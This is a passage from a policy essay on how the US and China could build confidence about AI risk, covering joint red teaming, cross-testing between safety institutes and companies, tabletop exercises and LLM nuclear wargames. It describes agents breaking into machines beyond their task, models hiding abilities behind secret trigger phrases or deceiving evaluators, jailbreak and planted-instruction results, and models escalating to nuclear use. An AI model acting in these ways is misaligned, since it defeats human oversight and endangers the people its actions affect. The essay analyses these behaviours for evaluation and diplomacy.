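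Surveys of the public are easier to find but less relevant. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of more than 23,000 adults in 32 countries, 83% of respondents in China agreed that products and services using AI "have more benefits than drawbacks", against 39% in the United States. But the question is about consumer products, and someone who likes those can still fear military uses of AI. Ipsos also recruits online, and warns that its respondents in countries such as China are more urban, educated and connected than the general population. Some Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

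In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Among the 352 who replied, the median answer was 28 years for those who had studied in China and 76 years for those who had studied in the United States. The survey is too old to show what either group thinks now, and it was about timing, not danger. But it gives a reason not to assume that experts who read the same papers will have the same expectations about AI.

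Even a survey of the right officials could mislead if they were asked only how concerned they were. In the earlier invented example, Parties A and B might both tell a pollster that they were "somewhat concerned" about an AI crisis, but A would join the channel and B would refuse, because A thought a crisis five times as likely. Researchers could learn more by describing an event, such as an AI agent entering a military network without orders, and asking officials to estimate the chance of it happening within five years and how much their country would lose. Officials may be unwilling to give such numbers to a foreign researcher, but two Track 2 delegations could each question their own members privately and exchange only the averages.

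### What governments pay to prevent

A government's public statements can overstate or understate its fears about AI, because it has other reasons to speak or keep quiet. China gains standing among poorer countries by presenting itself as the responsible power. An American official who says that Xi accepts human control can present that as an achievement of a summit. A government that privately fears an accident might keep quiet to avoid admitting a weakness or giving its rival a bargaining advantage.

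A government's requests in private talks are more revealing, though still ambiguous. At the Geneva talks in 2024, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese delegation wanted export controls lifted. This could mean that Beijing worried more about chips than about catastrophe, or that it also wanted a safety agreement but thought Washington wanted one badly enough to make concessions. Carnegie opposes any bargain of "chips for safety". If Washington refuses such a bargain, later rounds should show more clearly whether China will discuss the risks for their own sake.

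A government's actions are the best evidence of its beliefs when they require some sacrifice and would make little sense without those beliefs. China's rules on public chatbots are an example. Companies must register their models and submit to security assessments, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. Compliance takes time and money that Beijing would presumably like them to spend on catching up. Beijing imposed these requirements chiefly to control the content that chatbots give the public, while leaving much of its guidance on biological misuse and loss of control voluntary. Chinese leaders probably worry about those dangers too, but they have sacrificed more to guard against disorder at home.

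The United States seems to have a different fear. Its chip restrictions of November 2026 cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Washington imposed them even though they cost American companies sales, which is some evidence that it sees powerful AI in Chinese hands as a danger. But it also lets Chinese companies buy one of Nvidia's advanced processors, the H200, under licence, The Straits Times reports, so it evidently does not think every advanced chip is too dangerous to sell. Still, each government has made its clearest sacrifices to guard against a danger that the other does not recognise, since Beijing does not see its own progress as a threat and few Americans worry that chatbots could harm the Communist Party.

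Military conduct is harder to interpret. Frudd reports that in the week after Xi's visit to Washington, the American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. American leaders may take the risk of accidents seriously and still think that falling behind China would be worse. A rival would learn more from the details of such a command than from its existence. If its officers delay a weapon that has failed its tests, or keep a human decision in a system that would be faster without one, they give up some military advantage to avoid an accident. Two bills by Senator Mark Kelly to preserve human judgement in the American armed forces would legally require some of that conduct, but Congress has not passed either.

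In nuclear command, neither government can observe the conduct that matters most. An American analyst cannot see whether a Chinese early-warning centre lets an algorithm filter what its officers see, and a Chinese analyst cannot see whether American systems do the same. The two governments agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Officers who met for that purpose could describe how a person checks a machine's warning before it reaches a leader. Their descriptions would still be unverified claims, but they would be more specific than "human control", so false ones would be easier to detect.

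## What joint red teaming can prove to a rival

In a joint red-teaming exercise, a rival's experts can watch a model fail, whereas they cannot check an officer's description of how people supervise a machine. Shoker and colleagues pointed out that red teaming a model often means discovering what it can do, which takes little background in machine learning. A diplomat could therefore take part alongside the engineers and see the danger firsthand.

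The workshop's two examples for joint red teaming, DEF CON and Locked Shields, did not bring hostile states together, and the best-documented tests since then haven't either. A suspicious government that sees an AI model fail might conclude that AI is dangerous, or only that the other side wants it to believe that.

### How a joint test would run

Suppose two rival governments want to know whether an AI agent, told to repair a faulty server, will break into other machines to finish the job.

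The two governments would first have to choose a model. The guest might suspect that the host had offered an unusually safe version to look responsible, or an unusually bad one to cause alarm. An open-weight model removes part of this doubt because each side can run its own copy. With a closed model, the guest has to trust the host about which version it is testing. The governments would also have to agree on which danger to test for, and some choices would favor one side. For example, a test of whether models repeat Communist Party talking points is likely to embarrass only one government.

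Next the two states would write the tasks and decide what counts as failure. An agent that scans a neighbouring machine without entering it might pass under one rule and fail under another. If the host wrote every task, it could train the model on them beforehand, and if the guest did, the host might suspect that some were designed to extract intelligence. Each side could write half the tasks and draw the final set by lot on the day of the test. They would need to agree on the scoring rules before anyone saw an answer, because afterwards each side would know which rules it preferred.

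The governments would then settle who gets access to what. A guest that sees only the model's answers cannot tell whether a filter outside the model is blocking the guest's requests. The host can also record the guest's questions and learn from them what the guest worries about.

Small settings, such as how long the agent may work and how many attempts it gets, can decide the test's outcome. A guest who saw only the final score could suspect that the host had repeated the run until it liked the result. Complete logs would remove much of this doubt. The two teams could also run the same tasks separately and compare results.

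The side that dislikes the results will want to keep them quiet, and the other may be tempted to leak them. The governments could agree beforehand to publish a joint summary whatever the results. Canada's AI safety institute recommends that testers explain their aims and methods openly but withhold material such as cyberattack datasets, according to the UK AI Security Institute's article *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). But rivals will be suspicious of anything withheld from them, so both would have to see more than the public does, which is hardest to arrange for the most dangerous subjects.

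### How far one result should move a sceptic

In the earlier example, Party B refused to join an incident channel because it put the yearly chance of an AI crisis at 0.4%, and joining was worthwhile for it only above 0.8%. B's estimate may be an average of two possibilities. Suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that AI failures are frequent, which would make the yearly risk of a crisis 1.5%, and an 80% chance that they are rare, which would make it 0.125%. The weighted average is 0.3% + 0.1% = 0.4%.

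B now takes part in a test, and the agent breaks into a machine it had no permission to touch. Suppose an honest test would show such a break-in 60% of the time if failures are frequent and 10% of the time if they are rare. Of 100 cases like B's, failures would be frequent in 20, and the test would show a break-in in 12 of those. Failures would be rare in the other 80, and the test would show a break-in in 8 of those. Failures are therefore frequent in 12 of the 20 cases with a break-in, so B should put the chance that they are frequent at 60%. Its estimate of the yearly risk rises to 0.6 × 1.5% + 0.4 × 0.125% = 0.95%. The channel would halve the risk of losing 1,000 units, so B expects to gain 4.75 units from it. B joins because this is more than the channel's cost of 4 units.

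But B may think there is an even chance that A staged the failure, perhaps by choosing a model that it knew would break out. A staged test shows a failure whether failures are frequent or rare. B would then expect to see a failure 80% of the time if they are frequent and 55% of the time if they are rare. Out of 100 cases, B would see a failure in 16 where failures are frequent and 44 where they are rare, so seeing one raises the chance that failures are frequent only from 20% to about 27%. B's estimate of the yearly risk becomes 0.49%, its expected gain is about 2.5, and it still refuses.

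With these numbers, B refuses even if it is much less suspicious than that, as long as it thinks the chance of staging is more than about 7%. Few rivals would start out below that, so the testing has to be joint. If B's engineers helped choose the version, wrote half the tasks and ran them on their own computers, A would have few opportunities to stage anything, and B could lower its suspicion to a few per cent without believing that A meant well.

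A government also has less reason to stage a failure in its own country's model than in the rival's, because showing the rival such a failure is somewhat embarrassing. The exception is a government that badly wants the rival to sign an agreement.

The agent might also behave perfectly, in which case B's estimate would fall to about 0.26%. Given B's starting beliefs, an honest test would end this way four times in five. A government that proposes a test only to frighten its rival into cooperating could easily make the rival less interested.

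### What friendly governments found when they tested together

Governments on good terms have already tried most of these steps. In October and November 2024, technical staff from the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, met every week to examine Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they chose well-known public tests that models already did well on because they wanted to learn how to test together rather than discover anything about Llama.

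One test consisted of school maths problems. The model solved 96.4% of them according to the American team and 94.8% according to the British team, but Singapore's first result was 89.9%. The three teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that they had extracted the final answers from the model's text in different ways and had allowed it different amounts of space for its working. After the corrections, Singapore's result was 96.2%.

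In a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the American team spent longer improving its instructions to the model and let it reason step by step. The team scored 82.7, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. The teams had deliberately chosen different instructions to see how much they mattered, so this gap was not the result of a mistake.

The three institutes were on friendly terms, so they cleared up the gap of more than six points in the maths test with a few debugging sessions. Rivals might take the same gap as a sign of cheating. To clear it up the same way, they would have to open their code and logs to each other, which suspicious governments would be slow to do.

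The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the network's second exercise, in which members produced 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Mandarin, to test whether two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, kept to their safety rules. Another AI model graded the answers, but native speakers who checked the grades found errors in several languages, especially Telugu and Farsi. Reviewers working in the same language with the same detailed guide could still reach different judgements. In an American-Chinese test, each side would therefore need its own speakers to check the other's translations, and the two sides would need an agreed rule for settling disputed grades.

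The third exercise, in July 2025, covered agents, which are harder to test because they take many steps and use software tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that members gave two models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to see whether they would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. The better model behaved safely in at most 57% of tasks in any language and the other in at most 35%, compared with highs of about 99% in earlier tests of ordinary conversation. The exercises used different models, subjects and amounts of data, so UK AISI treats the gap only as a hint that agents are harder to make safe.

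The graders were a bigger problem. The two AI models that judged the agents disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were too lenient in most languages. In a separate set of hacking tasks, faults in the test computers affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the agents failed. A government that disliked the results could cite either problem as a respectable reason to ignore them.

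Honest errors can do as much damage as suspected fraud. Suppose B fully trusts A, but the grader in their test is wrong a quarter of the time, in either direction. The same reported failure would raise B's estimate only to about 0.56%, and B would refuse. Having people check the important verdicts may therefore matter as much as guarding against fraud.

The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The published accounts of its three exercises list no Chinese participants. In the second exercise, Singapore ran the tests in Mandarin and Australia repeated them. Chinese institutions may have joined other governments' tests with less publicity, but the best-known intergovernmental programme has run without them.

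Beijing could also doubt that the network is neutral, because its American member, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has said that it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions (CAISI, 2026). Washington and Beijing may instead start with direct talks, since Bessent expects them to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

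### Two competitors test each other

Rival companies have come closer than governments to the arrangement the workshop had in mind. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its safety tests on the other's released models. They used the public interfaces, and each company relaxed some of the filters around its models to keep them from blocking the tests. They exchanged results before publishing to catch serious misunderstandings.

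Anthropic used its model Claude to hold thousands of simulated conversations with OpenAI's models and to score them. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, such as planning attacks on sporting events and shopping for nuclear materials. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude models in turn and found that they were very good at following an operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. They resisted some jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, less well than OpenAI's reasoning models did. They also refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in tests of whether models invent facts.

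Each company published results in which its competitor did better. A company that only wanted to advertise itself would have left those results out, so readers have some reason to believe the rest. Rival governments could make their reports more credible in the same way, by including findings that are awkward for them.

But both sets of tests were slightly unfair. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and it presented tools to OpenAI's models in an unfamiliar format. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with these tools in about 6% of the conversations. One of OpenAI's tests reused attacks devised against OpenAI's own models, which may have made the test easier for Claude. In one jailbreak test, Claude did about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for its automated grader's mistakes. Both companies explained these problems and warned readers against exact comparisons. If a Chinese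 laboratory had accidentally handicapped American models in this way, many American officials would probably have assumed it was deliberate.

The companies tested each other's models with little access. Anthropic could not see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models and had to leave out tests that depended on it, yet it still learned a good deal about how the models behaved. This result is encouraging for governments that want to reveal as little as possible. But the companies' ties limit the comparison with rival states, since both answer to the same courts and several of Anthropic's founders used to work at OpenAI.

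Bowman and colleagues expect such close coordination to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because it takes so much organising. They think publishing tests for others to run may work better at scale. Rivals who did this would not have to give each other access to their models, but each would have to take the other's word for its results.

### When one government tests the other's models

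The United States has already tested Chinese models without China's cooperation. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When attacked with a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that outsiders had planted to divert them from their task.

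A Chinese official could easily have found a reason to dismiss these findings. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced them as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" that showed American dominance. The same study counted how often each model repeated what CAISI considered misleading Chinese government narratives, and Beijing would not regard all of those answers as failures. The security findings may still be sound. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so Chinese engineers can repeat the jailbreaking test themselves without trusting anyone in Washington.

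A later study shows how far two testers can differ without either being dishonest. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model was level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) placed it about eight months behind. The two had chosen different tests, and some of CAISI's were not public, so developers could not have trained on them. CAISI also committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Both precautions would be useful in a joint test.

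Keeping test tasks secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but it also means the other side can't check the questions. Rivals could solve this by exchanging sealed tasks and opening them only after the models had finished. Each set would then be useless for later tests, so the rivals would have to keep writing new ones.

In July 2026 Britain joined the United States in testing a Chinese model, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, for hacking ability. The results appeared in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a week after the model's release. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting a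 browser flaw, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

UK AISI and CAISI disclosed weaknesses in this comparison. They could run only a few tests because of how they had to host K3, and they tested the closed American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The announcement does not mention Moonshot AI taking part in the work. A second government's involvement makes a test more convincing when that government might have wanted a different result. Britain is an American ally, so its agreement would do little to persuade a sceptic in Beijing.

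A Chinese developer who helped American testers find a weakness could also fear that Washington would cite it in a future ban. In October 2026 the American government ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, citing data security and other risks, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). The newspaper does not connect the order with CAISI's tests.

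### What a sound test can miss

A model may behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it. UK AISI advises testers to make tasks realistic partly for this reason. The risks listed in the third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework also include models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, according to *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* in The Indian Express.

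If models can hide bad behaviour during a test, good behaviour is weak evidence that they are safe. Failures may be unreliable evidence too. Bowman and colleagues worry that artificial scenarios may draw out behaviour that would seldom occur in real use. An agent might break into the neighbouring machine only because the exercise suggests that it should. Testers could reduce both problems by copying the working conditions of a real network, though a government would be reluctant to show a rival what its own networks look like.

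A developer can also train a model to hide an ability, for example by having it show the ability only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. Testers who did not know the phrase could work for weeks and find nothing. Joint testing is therefore much better at proving that a model can do something than at proving that it cannot. B could learn from a test that agents like A's sometimes break out, but not that A has no model trained to attack B's networks.

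A rival is least likely to test the models that worry it most. No government will let a foreign team examine the system that filters its missile warnings, so a joint test would almost certainly use a public model. Even small changes to a model's setup can alter how it behaves. Bowman and colleagues caution that many of their findings would not apply to ChatGPT, even though it ran on the models they tested, because OpenAI adds its own instructions and filters. A military system may differ far more from the model tested, and officers will use it in their own ways. Testing a public model could still help if armed forces build on similar ones, since both sides would learn which kinds of failure to look for in their own systems.

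Successful tests can also increase fear of the other side. The assessment of Kimi K3 found it well behind the best American models. Three weeks later Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, cited the assessment in a letter that called this a "critical moment in PRC model development". The letter drew on other evidence, including a researcher's warning that K3 lacked the guardrails to keep it from escaping a test environment. Khanna wanted a leader for CAISI, a much milder response than an arms race. But his letter shows how easily people can treat a test of whether a model is dangerous as a measure of how fast a rival is catching up.

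After an honest failure, B expected to gain 4.75 from the channel and lose 4, so it was willing to open it. But if the same test also convinced B that A's agents were much better than its own at attacking networks, B might value the secrecy of its defences more highly. If its expected loss then rose from 4 to 5, B would refuse.

The choice of task can limit this risk. To learn whether an agent stays within its limits, testers can put it on a simple network where breaking out takes no skill and count how often it does so. This would reveal very little about its hacking ability. A test like the one with 32 steps reveals much more, so rivals would do better to run several simpler tests first.

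## What tabletop exercises can show

Rival governments can hold a tabletop exercise to study what their officials would do if they heard that an AI agent had broken out of a network. They would need a joint test to measure how often agents escape, because the designers of an exercise decide in advance that the agent does. The quality of an exercise's evidence about how people respond depends heavily on who plays.

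### How designers build an exercise

The designers write a scenario that explains how the crisis began, and give each player a role with its own duties and information. Play then proceeds in moves, in which the players hear a briefing, argue about what to do and make a decision. Between moves the designers introduce new events, such as a second attack or a false rumour. Afterwards everyone meets for a debrief and explains what they believed at each point, because two teams can make the same decision for opposite reasons.

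*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple tabletop exercise used by RAND, an American research organisation. It lasts two hours and needs no preparation, and its 10 to 16 players act as senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first move, a huge cyberattack is under way and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second, set about a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls and whose motives nobody understands. In each move, the players must recommend a response to the president.

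All of RAND's players are on the same side. In a two-sided exercise, the teams sit in separate rooms and the organisers carry messages between them. The organisers can delay a message or leave out part of it to see what happens when a hotline works badly.

### What the players can learn

In a joint exercise, rivals can learn about each other's procedures, find a scenario nobody had considered, and meet people they may later have to call. Shoker and colleagues also hoped that states would discover weaknesses in their own emergency procedures and share better ones.

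Players in a tabletop exercise can learn about a rival government's procedures from how the other team responds, provided that team behaves as real officials would. For example, the American team might find that the Chinese team cannot answer a message until a superior approves the wording.

A new scenario is closer to data about AI risk, but it shows only that a sequence of events is conceivable. For example, a player might point out that an agent could keep running on a customer's computer after the developer shut down its own servers. Engineers could then test whether that happens.

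Personal contacts can be useful later, though they are not data. After China suspended military talks in 2022, American officials used Track 2 meetings to suggest at what level the talks might resume and what they might cover, then negotiated the details officially. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, described this in WXXI News' *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026).

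An exercise could still change a government's estimate of the danger. In the earlier invented example, Party B put the yearly chance of an AI crisis at 0.4% and would join an incident channel only above 0.8%. Suppose B reached that figure by assuming a 10% chance of a serious AI incident each year and a 4% chance that such an incident would grow into a crisis. A joint model test might change B's estimate of how likely an incident is, and an exercise might change its estimate of the chance of escalation. If B watched its own experienced officials nearly retaliate over an accident in an exercise and raised the chance of escalation from 4% to 10%, its yearly estimate would rise to 1%, and it would join.

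### What exercises on AI crises have found

Smith and colleagues report four runs of the cyberattack scenario. The players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent, and many of these responses were incompatible. Retaliating against China, for instance, would do nothing to stop a rogue agent and would antagonise a government whose help might be needed. The players made it a high priority to find out quickly who was responsible. They doubted that the government could do this alone, because most AI experts work for companies, and the owners of the affected networks hold much of the information.

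European officials faced similar problems. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND's European branch developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented model whose developer had government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second stage, a rival developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer would no longer solve the problem.

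The European players spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis instead of responding. Officials who can't decide that may also not know whether to call a rival government. The players also had no independent way to assess FlowGPT and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. A government in that position can pass the developer's assurances on to a rival but can't vouch for them.

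Participants also disagreed over whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. None of those adversaries took part, so the exercises could not show how they would have used the intelligence.

### Who plays the other side

Organisers often ask their own nationals to play the rival. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes games at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, in which participants play the nations on both sides of an invented conflict. If Americans play the Chinese side, such a game can show what they expect China to do and whether American plans depend on that expectation, but it is much worse at showing that the expectation is wrong.

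In a simulation from the 2010s, an American team moved an aircraft carrier to reassure Beijing, but the move alarmed the Chinese participants. An American playing a Chinese admiral might well have recognised the gesture as friendly, because he would have shared the American team's thinking.

At least one exercise on military AI has included both American and Chinese experts. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes a role-play from a series of unofficial talks between them. In the scenario, a weapon from one fictional country hit a plane and killed another country's pilot, and the attacker tried to show that an algorithm had malfunctioned. The participants quickly recognised that nobody would believe this in a relationship as tense as the one between the US and China.

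According to a former American official who took part, the role-play was "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had preferred to discuss broad principles and now saw the need for detail. The group went on to draft standards for testing AI weapons. Since neither country would let the other investigate its accidents, the standards were to cover how each country should investigate its own and keep a faulty weapon out of service until the country had fixed the problem.

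This account comes from one unnamed American, and the Chinese participants may remember it differently. But Xiao Qian raises the same worry in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, warning that governments may increasingly see system failures as signs of hostile intent.

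The Track 2 talks on AI between Xiao's centre and the Brookings Institution have reached 14 rounds and mostly produced research reports and glossaries. According to Brookings (2025), the teams found early on that they couldn't understand each other's views precisely because they lacked common definitions of important terms. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow, told China Daily that comparing definitions helped the two sides "map out where our risk perceptions actually diverge".

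A glossary would help teams prepare for an exercise, since they could otherwise misread a message because of one word, but it does not show what people do under pressure. There seems to be no published account of an AI crisis exercise since 2025 with both American and Chinese players. Participants may have kept one private, as they often do with Track 2 work. R. David Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings talks, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" over what such meetings produce. That would help players try out concessions, but it also keeps outsiders from learning what happened.

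### How far to believe the results

Exercises usually involve small, unrepresentative groups. RAND chooses players for their careers and knowledge, and officials who think the danger is exaggerated are probably less willing to take part. Four runs is also a very small sample. If half of all such groups favoured some response, all four would favour it by chance one time in 16.

An exercise's scenario can also determine its lesson. RAND's players asked for better ways to analyse rogue agents after RAND had told them that rogue agents were attacking. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a companion report on a biological scenario, lists better biological surveillance among the proposed capabilities. Both ideas may be good, but the exercises don't show which danger should get the funding. The American-Chinese role-play has the same weakness, because its organisers wanted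 to demonstrate that principles alone were not enough.

Players also have little at stake. They may retaliate too readily because nobody will die, or hold back because their colleagues are watching.

Finally, the organisation that designs an exercise usually takes the notes and writes the report. RAND's donors include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long funded work on catastrophic AI risk, though RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. In 2025, the think tank CIGI held a day-long exercise with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office. Its report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios. The players may have reached that conclusion themselves, but readers have to trust the authors on that.

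Smith and colleagues partly answer the concern about small groups. They cite Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental law and policy, for the idea that games are useful when people do not yet know which factors matter in a policy problem. One perceptive player can raise a question that everyone else missed, so a small group is a serious problem only if readers treat its choices as a forecast.

Forecasting would require many more games. Girven, who works on RAND's games, says the team ran 52 in about a year, covering nine scenarios and taking more than 1,400 hours of players' time. Smith and colleagues plan to look for trends once a scenario has been played enough times.

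Repetition is more informative when the organisers change one condition at a time. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme, and two colleagues did this in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), using a wargame with 580 players. Some teams learned that their nuclear command system was vulnerable to a cyberattack, and some learned that they could hack into the enemy's. Fear of a vulnerability gave teams no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Confidence in their own cyberattack was more dangerous because it encouraged them to target the enemy's nuclear forces.

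The same method could test an AI incident channel. Suppose 40 groups face the same simulated cyberattack, and a coin toss decides which 20 have a working channel. If 14 of the groups without a channel recommend retaliation and only 5 of the groups with one do, the channel is probably the reason for the difference. The lack of real stakes matters less in this comparison because it affects both sets. But with 12 players per group, the study would need 480 people. Researchers can find that many students or retired officers, but not that many of the Chinese and American officials who would handle such a crisis.

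Rivals could deal with biased reports more simply by having each delegation write its own account of the exercise. Any disagreement between the accounts about what happened would itself be useful to know about.

### Language models as players

Researchers can repeat a game more easily if language models play it. Rivera and co-authors (2024) had five models, all now several generations old, play countries in an invented world and found that all showed some tendency to escalate. In another early study, Lamparth and co-authors (2024) compared models with national security experts in an American-Chinese crisis. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Lamparth's team found the models significantly more aggressive and easily swayed by how the scenario was framed.

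Payne, a scholar at King's College London, had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. In each turn, both models announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose an action, which could be different. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level of escalation.

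| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack, or went further | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These figures are imprecise. Each model played only 14 times, counting both sides of a game against itself, so 7% is a single case. Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars came from a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 itself had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other, neither of which was cautious. Payne found that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, but that figure includes alerts and threats, so it is not the rate of nuclear use.

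No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Their mildest action was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

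This is a good reason for a government to test a model under several kinds of pressure before letting it advise on a crisis. A ministry that had tried GPT-5.2 only without deadlines could have concluded that it was unlikely to escalate. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* discusses a test of older models in which China's Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45% of the time and two American models chose it about as often. Some models recommended escalation more often to Western states than to Russia or China, so two rivals using the same model might get different advice about the same crisis.

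A government cannot use the simulations to estimate how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis. Payne's game had winners and losers, and he described one of the two powers as having a risk-tolerant leader, which may have encouraged bold play. No human teams played the same games for comparison. A defence ministry would also give a model different instructions and, ideally, have an officer question its advice. The games also do not show how Chinese or American officials would respond to an accident.

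Payne's accident rule could still be useful in exercises with human teams. When the software changes a player's action, only that player knows it was an accident, and the opponent sees just the result. Organisers could measure how often an honest explanation works.

### An agent in the power grid

Suppose Chinese and Philippine coastguard ships have collided and American warships are heading for the area. At two in the morning, engineers in a Chinese coastal province find an AI agent in the network that controls their power grid. The power is still on, but the agent's traffic leads to an American cloud provider. An American company had told the agent to test a customer's security, and the agent had followed a maintenance connection into the grid. Neither team knows this at the start of the exercise.

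According to The Straits Times, experts from the Brookings-Tsinghua talks have warned that a government might have only minutes to judge whether a cyber operation was an attack. The two governments would need different information in the first hours.

| Subject | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Whether the agent can cut the power, and whether it is in other networks | Whether the company can stop it, and whether copies are running elsewhere |
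| Origin | Whether American officials ordered the intrusion | Whose agent it is, and whether an American agency is secretly in the same network |
| Purpose | Whether the intrusion is connected with the warships | Whether Beijing thinks that it is |
| Next step | How Washington would react if China disabled the cloud provider's computers | Who in Beijing can receive an explanation, and what they would accept as proof |

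The question about American agencies may be the hardest. A diplomat who wants to tell Beijing "this isn't ours" must first check with the military and the intelligence services, which may refuse to answer or take all night. Players who had held such jobs could show how long the check takes and whether the diplomat would send a message before hearing back.

The Chinese team has to get that message to someone who can act on it. Calls on the existing defence telephone link require 48 hours' notice, so the players would need the new AI incident channel or another route, and the debrief would show which one they trusted. It could also show whether a duty officer would dare to wake a superior to pass on an American explanation that might be false.

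New events could then make things worse. An hour in, Chinese engineers disconnect a substation as a precaution and a hospital loses power. To the Chinese leadership, the outage looks like the result of an American intrusion. The American company then reports that it has stopped the agent, and Washington passes this on in good faith, but a copy is still running. The organisers could give some groups this early message and others a correct one two hours later, to learn whether a mistaken reassurance does more harm than silence.

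The American team could share the agent's logs and the company's instructions to it as proof that nobody ordered the intrusion. Both would reveal something about American technology, and the team's internal arguments would show how much its members were prepared to expose.

The exercise could also test a rule before governments adopt it. Melanie Sisson of Brookings has proposed that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's strategically important infrastructure. If both countries had accepted this rule, saying that the agent acted alone might sound like admitting that Washington had broken it. American players might then hesitate to give the one explanation that could calm Beijing. Drafters could avoid this problem by adding a clause on how to report an accident.

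Neither delegation would bring a map of its real grid or reveal secret procedures. Players also know that the other government will hear how they behaved. One American participant in the talks in Thailand assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans, and he welcomed this as a way to get his message across. A Chinese team that wanted to deter Washington might therefore act more aggressively in an exercise than its government would in reality.

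Running the scenario again with a Chinese agent in an American grid would make that harder to sustain, because the Chinese team would now want Washington to believe the intrusion was an accident. The American players would also have to decide whether to accept the kind of evidence they had offered Beijing in the first game.

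## What must be defined before an AI incident channel works

If an American AI agent turned up in a Chinese power grid, officials in both capitals would need to know who answers the AI incident channel, when to use it and what to put in a message. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create the channel, and each government's official text contains one sentence about it. Officials have publicly defined almost nothing about how it will work, though they may have settled more in private.

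### From a proposal to one sentence

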